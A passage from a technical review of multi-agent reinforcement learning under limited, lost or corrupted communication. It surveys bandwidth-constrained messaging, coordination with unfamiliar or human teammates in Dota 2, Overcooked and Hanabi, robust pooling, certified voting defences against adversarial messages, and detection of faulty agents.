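In the two-bit game, the teacher always outputs the exclusive-or. When agent 1 holds a 0, the teacher outputs 0 and 1 equally often, so the student learns to choose between them at random. Both students do this, and the team scores 0.25, the same as with zero-filling. Further training on the reward would bring the team's score back to 0.5. Distillation therefore works best when an agent's own history reveals most of what the teacher's decision depends on.

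### Small messages and weak links

Some links keep working but can carry only a little data. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) points out that many designs make this problem worse than necessary. In CommNet, for example, an agent sends its hidden state as its message, so cutting the message to four numbers to save bandwidth also leaves the agent with only four numbers for its own decisions.

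Their design, SLIM, uses a separate small network to write the messages, while the policy keeps a representation 128 numbers wide. To compare designs fairly, they limit the bandwidth per agent to

σ × k × d ≤ β,

where σ is the fraction of the team that an agent sends to, k is the number of rounds per step and d is the number of values per message. An agent that sends 16 values to half the team in two rounds uses a budget of 16.

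At a budget of 64, SLIM had an average success rate of 97.2% on a medium-difficulty traffic junction, against 77.0% for CommNet, over four training runs. As the budget fell from 64 to 1, SLIM's results declined only slightly, while most other designs became much worse. However, a budget of 1 still lets an agent send a full floating-point number, which may hold dozens of bits, while the two-bit game would need only one.

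Canesse and colleagues also trained a new team for every bandwidth budget, so their results help a designer who knows the bandwidth in advance but do not show what happens if it shrinks after training. They did not model lost messages either.

Pina and colleagues compressed messages of ten numbers with the discrete cosine transform, a signal-processing method that rewrites a list as a sum of waves. The sender transmits only some of the waves' coefficients (six instead of ten at 40% compression), and the receiver uses them to reconstruct an approximate message. Win rates in StarCraft battles fell as compression increased, but the agents still learned, and in one battle they remained well ahead of agents without messages. The agents trained with the compression in place, so they could adapt their messages to it. The experiment tested only the loss of detail, because every message still arrived.

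In practice, whether a link works often depends on where the agents are. Fan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment*, simulated drones that provide radio coverage to moving points on the ground. Two drones can exchange messages only while the signal between them is strong enough, and each one observes only nearby points. With five drones and ten points, the averages over three training runs were:

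| Arrangement | Share of points covered |
|---|---|
| Messages between all drones | 0.78 |
| Messages only over strong links | 0.76 |
| MAPPO | 0.68 |
| Same network with messages disabled | 0.65 |

Losing the weak links reduced performance only slightly, perhaps because drones that are far apart have less to coordinate. Performance fell much more when all messages were lost. The share of covered points that several drones covered at once also rose from 0.12 to 0.19, which suggests that the drones used the messages mainly to divide up the area.

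### Robots that must not collide

When robots share a space, a wrong guess about a teammate's position can cause an accident. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the robots a safe default for when information is missing.

In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), each robot plans a short sequence of moves and refines it when messages arrive. If none arrive, it continues from its previous plan. Training included no communication failures, but four robots still reliably reached their goals without collisions when messages were off for 75% of an episode. An advantage of keeping the old plan is that teammates may already have taken it into account.

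Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, combine several remedies for teams of 20 to 100 warehouse robots. They divide the robots into four fixed groups. Within a group, a coordinator always knows every robot's position and chooses all their moves. Only messages between groups can get lost. At each step, a coordinator does the following:

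1. It collects the other groups' messages. For each missing one, a recurrent network makes a prediction from earlier messages, with a flag to mark the gap.
2. From this information, it picks one entry from a short list of abstract instructions.
3. A second policy proposes moves for the group's robots. It receives the group's own positions and goals and the chosen instruction, but not the other groups' messages.
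4. A safety filter works out every cell that the other groups' robots could reach in one step. If a proposed move could cause a collision, the filter looks for a safe alternative that changes at most two robots' moves. If it finds none, the whole group waits.

The short list of instructions limits how much a bad prediction can affect the proposed moves. With eight possible instructions, at most three bits from other groups can reach the second policy. The groups also reduce network traffic. If 100 robots all reported to each other, they would send 9,900 reports per step, but with four groups they need at most 300.

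The teams were trained and tested at loss rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, with 100 test episodes for each trained policy. In teams of 40 and 60 robots, a larger share reached their goals than with IC3Net, a descendant of CommNet, at all three loss rates. The comparison doesn't isolate the predictor's effect, because IC3Net also lacks the groups and the safety filter.

At 20% message loss, no robots collided in the tests with 40 to 100 robots, and the filter changed between 3% and 8% of the proposed moves. The proof that the filter prevents collisions between groups assumes that each coordinator has the other robots' true positions. When a message is lost, the filter uses a predicted position instead, so a bad prediction can still lead to a collision. Sun and colleagues do not report collision rates at 40% or 60% loss, where the filter would depend on predictions much more often.

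## Unfamiliar and faulty teammates

Even when every link works, a teammate can follow conventions the agent never learned or contribute wrong values to the pool. OpenAI Five encountered unfamiliar conventions when it played alongside people.

### OpenAI Five's human teammates

In April 2019, OpenAI presented a cooperative mode in which OpenAI Five controlled some of a team's heroes and people played the others. During training, copies of the same network had always controlled all five heroes. OpenAI had considered holding such a match at the 2018 championship but assumed it would need special training. OpenAI was "very surprised" that the mode worked as well as it did.

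The evidence consists of impressions from testers, who felt supported by the AI heroes, learned from them and had fun. Sheever, a Dota commentator, recalled that one of the heroes had sacrificed itself for her. OpenAI gave no comparison of mixed teams with teams of five copies or five people, so it is unclear how much strength a team lost when people joined it. The public could also try the cooperative mode later that month, but the 99.4% win rate comes from the competitive games.

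Neither OpenAI's post nor the description of the network by Berner and colleagues covers how the cross-hero pool treated heroes played by people. A person produces no features to pool, so OpenAI may have pooled over the remaining copies only. Alternatively, it may have run a copy for the person's hero as well and discarded the copy's actions. The copy's next input would still need a "previous action". If OpenAI filled that field with the discarded action, the pool could have passed on an action the person never took.

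### Strangers in the kitchen

Controlled experiments with other games were less encouraging. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks, who can both see the whole kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it for a shared reward of 20 points.

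The researchers trained some agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises only with copies of itself, and others with a model that imitated people. They had recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and split these games into two groups. They built the training model from one group and a second imitation model from the other. All the agents then played with the second model.

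The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the human model they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The human model's mistakes don't fully explain this, because an agent trained with that same model did much better. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and waited there while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

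Carroll and colleagues then tested the agents with 60 people. Agents trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, possibly because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. The main analysis left out 41 games, many of them because the person had not cooperated. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

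### Strangers at the card table

The failure was much worse in Hanabi, where players can learn to give a hint any meaning. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using several network designs. They then compared each agent's score (out of 25) when playing with its training partner to its score with other agents trained by the same method.

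| Training method | With training partner | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, a leading self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One SAD agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner it had not trained with took the hint to mean "play your second card".

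Other-Play prevents many such conventions by giving each agent its own random relabelling of the colours in every training game. A rule tied to one colour fails during training because the partner sees a different colour. In the paper's example, two strangers choose among ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two strangers match one time in nine and average 0.11. Agents trained with Other-Play choose the tenth lever, the only one that strangers can single out, and score 0.9.

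Designers have to supply the symmetries for Other-Play, and some private conventions remain. One Other-Play agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". Card prediction, an extra training task in which agents predict whether their cards are playable, helped more than Other-Play alone.

Twenty members of a board game club also played with two of the agents. They averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent, losing all their lives in 45% of games, and 9.15 with a self-play agent, losing all their lives in 85%. Some self-play agents had failed with every unfamiliar partner, but this one had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random training seed, so a high score with such agents is a poor guide to success with people.

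Pools of learned features also rely on conventions, because the agents have to agree on what each feature represents. Suppose each agent in the two-bit game passes one learned feature to its teammate. One team learns to pass b and another to pass 1 − b, and both score 1. If agent 1 comes from the first team and agent 2 from the second, each infers the wrong value for the other's bit. Both name the wrong answer every time, and the team scores 0. This problem doesn't arise if the agents pass their raw bits instead.

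### What later methods have achieved

Newer methods have reduced the drop in score when agents play with unfamiliar teammates. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that the scores of Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi fell from 23.98 to 17.36 with such teammates. The scores of its own agents fell significantly less, and even a version without conventions worked better with unfamiliar teammates. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents discover useful relabellings themselves, which improved play between separately trained agents.

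Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that it helped self-play agents work with new people. But Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that varied surroundings do not always prevent private conventions. In a task where two agents must meet at one of two goals, agents trained by Jha and colleagues' method coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners.

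Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the partners and the surroundings:

1. They trained several agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, and kept early, middle and late versions of each.
2. They trained a new agent with these partners, again in random kitchens.
3. Alongside its policy, the new agent learned to predict the next state, which depends partly on what its partner does.

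When both the partner and the goal positions were new, this agent scored about twice as much as one trained with Jha and colleagues' method. In Overcooked, 73 people played with it and five alternatives in two kitchens. It had the highest average score, even though it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the alternatives had. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

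The agent adapted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, since that partner was likely to add another. With a weaker partner, it walked to a different pot where its onion would complete a soup. It relied only on observations of what the partner did, not on features from the partner's network. However, the test does not cover tasks like the two-bit game, where a partner's behaviour can't reveal the missing information in time.

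### Why Dota 2 may be more forgiving

Dota 2 may tolerate unfamiliar teammates better than Overcooked and Hanabi do, though this is an inference from how the games work, not an experimental result. Carroll and colleagues suggest that mixed teams did well in Dota 2 because the AI heroes were individually strong, rather than because they coordinated well with people. A hero that collects gold or kills an enemy helps its team even if no teammate responds. But in Overcooked, a cook in a narrow kitchen can block its partner completely, and in Hanabi, three misplayed cards end the game.

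Shared vision probably helped too, because the copies could observe every hero on their team, whoever controlled it. They had also trained with varied items and with heroes selected at random from a pool of 17, which allows 4.9 million match-ups, so they could not depend on having the same heroes beside them. Those heroes had, however, always followed the same policy.

OpenAI could have separated individual strength from teamwork by having the same people play with its heroes and with human teammates of equal individual skill.

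### Wrong values in the pool

A wrong value can do more harm than a missing one. In the two-bit game, agents that know their links are down can name 0 instead and score 0.5. If agent 1 receives b₂ flipped and trusts it, agent 1 is always wrong and the team scores 0. If the flip happens with probability ε, the team scores 1 − ε on average, so trusting the input beats naming 0 only when ε is below 0.5.

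With more agents, the damage depends on the pooling function. Suppose five agents each report a feature between 0 and 1, such as the probability that an enemy is near. The correct value is 0.1 for all of them, but some wrongly report 1. The trimmed mean in this table drops the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest.

| Pool | No wrong reports | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
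| Maximum | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Statisticians measure this resistance by the *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of bad values that can shift the result without limit. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) points out that a single bad value can do this to the mean, the sum or the maximum. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2, according to *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021). The breakdown point of a trimmed mean depends on how much it trims, and here it is 2/5.

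Restricting features to a fixed range limits how much a faulty agent can distort their mean. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, one faulty agent among n can shift the mean by at most 1/n. The restriction does little to protect the maximum, because one agent can still raise it to 1.

The direction of the error also matters. A report that is too low changes the maximum only if it comes from the agent that should have supplied the maximum. If one of five agents correctly reports 0.9, the maximum is still 0.9 even when the other four wrongly report 0. But if that agent is the faulty one and its report is too low, the team loses the warning.

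*Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (2025) found a similar pattern in networks that classify graphs. Max-pooling can be particularly vulnerable when an attacker chooses which node to change, but may hold up better than sum- or mean-pooling when changes are spread more evenly.

A system that tolerates lost messages may not tolerate false ones. In a perception task in *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), agents combined reports by taking their maximum, and late or missing messages did little harm to performance. A false report could still raise that maximum.

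### True and false alarms

With max pooling, a single agent can raise an alarm, whether true or false. If four agents report 0.1 and the fifth reports 1, the pool receives the same five numbers whether the fifth agent has seen an enemy or has a broken sensor. No pooling function can distinguish the two cases from these numbers alone. The median is 0.1 in both cases, so using it would remove the false alarm but also the true one.

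The rule for combining reports determines how many agents must agree. With five agents, the maximum is high if one agent reports a high value, the second-largest value is high if two do, and the median is high if three do. Requiring more high reports makes sense when several agents can usually see the same thing. When each agent watches a different area, it suppresses what only one agent can see, which is the information the team shares inputs to obtain.

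False alarms also become more common as the team grows. Suppose an enemy is present in 1% of time steps, one agent always detects it, and each agent independently raises a false alarm in 1% of steps. A max-pooled alarm is then correct about 17% of the time with five agents and less than 2% of the time with a hundred.

A policy can check an alarm against other evidence, such as its own observations or whether the alarm persists. But it is unlikely to learn to do this if every input was correct during training.

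### Voting over small groups of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, developed a defence that works even if an attacker can rewrite some messages at will. Their method, the Ablated Message Ensemble, has two stages:

1. During training, each agent's policy receives its own observations and k randomly chosen messages from teammates. All the messages are genuine.
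2. When acting, the agent runs this policy on every possible group of k messages. It takes the action with the most votes or, if actions are continuous, the median of each component.

In one experiment, nine agents searched for food, and each formed all 28 possible pairs from the eight messages it received. If two messages are corrupt, 13 pairs include at least one of them and 15 are clean. For continuous actions, each component of the final action must then lie within the range of values produced from the clean pairs, whatever the corrupt messages contain. For discrete actions, the guarantee requires the winning action to have at least 14 votes, so that at least one comes from a clean pair.

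The general condition for continuous actions is that more than half of the groups are clean. If an agent receives M messages and C of them are corrupt, this means

(M − C choose k) > ½ (M choose k).

The condition can be met only if fewer than half of the messages are corrupt, so the method offers no protection in the two-bit game, where each agent has one teammate. It also guarantees only that the action stays close to what the agent might have done with clean messages, which may not be the best action.

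Sun and colleagues tested the defence on the food task and on a ten-agent stock-management task, using five training runs for each. The strongest attacker had learned which false messages would reduce one agent's reward most. Without a defence, the agent sometimes did worse than one that received no messages. With the defence, its reward stayed close to normal when one or two messages were corrupt. With three, the guarantee no longer applied, but the agent still did better than without the defence.

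This protection reduces performance when no messages are corrupt, because the policy can combine only two messages at a time. In the food task, larger groups gave higher rewards without an attack, but the guarantee for two corrupt messages would not hold with groups of three. The agent also has to run its policy 28 times for each decision.

To save computation, an agent can vote over a random selection of pairs. Using even one random pair gave much higher rewards under attack than using no defence. One pair involves no vote and is clean only 54% of the time, so part of the benefit must come from relying on few messages at once.

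Voting has the same weakness as the median. It relies on genuine messages overlapping enough to suggest similar actions. If only one teammate has seen an enemy, 7 of the 28 pairs include its message, and the other 21 can outvote them.

The defence is also hard to apply to pooled inputs, because each agent needs its teammates' features separately to pool them in different groups, and they can't be recovered from a pooled vector. Networks with several rounds of exchange, such as CommNet, are even harder to protect. After the first round, a faulty agent has influenced every teammate's features, so there may be no clean messages left to form a majority.

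### Finding the faulty agent

Another approach is to identify faulty agents. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tested this on simulated traffic lights that had learned to exchange information. Its detector gives each agent a suspicion score based on unusual patterns in the agent's behaviour and in how much its neighbours rely on it. The probability that a faulty agent scored higher than a healthy one, which would be 0.5 by guessing, was 0.843 with 25 agents when the attack flipped observations, and 0.982 with 100 agents for two other kinds of attack.

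Murimi stresses that detection does not by itself protect the team. The agents must still decide how to treat a suspect, and excluding a healthy agent loses genuine information. Detection also leaves the learned way of communicating unchanged, which *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) identifies as a shortcoming of many earlier defences.

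If each agent filters its inputs separately, the agents may also end up with different information. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem for agents that exchange network parameters during training. Trimming extreme values can leave each agent with a different subset, and it doesn't remove false values within the normal range. The paper proposes that agents relay what they receive, so that others can compare copies that arrived by different routes. Separate filtering could cause a similar problem for pooled inputs during execution, because agents with different copies of a pooled vector may fail to coordinate their actions.

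Cross-checking and voting both need enough genuine messages to arrive. Hu and colleagues, who developed the Herald module for predicting lost messages, point out that heavy losses leave an agent with little evidence for spotting a manipulated message. In the food task, if 90% of genuine messages get lost but an attacker's two messages always arrive, an agent receives an average of 0.6 genuine messages per step, and the false ones usually form the majority.
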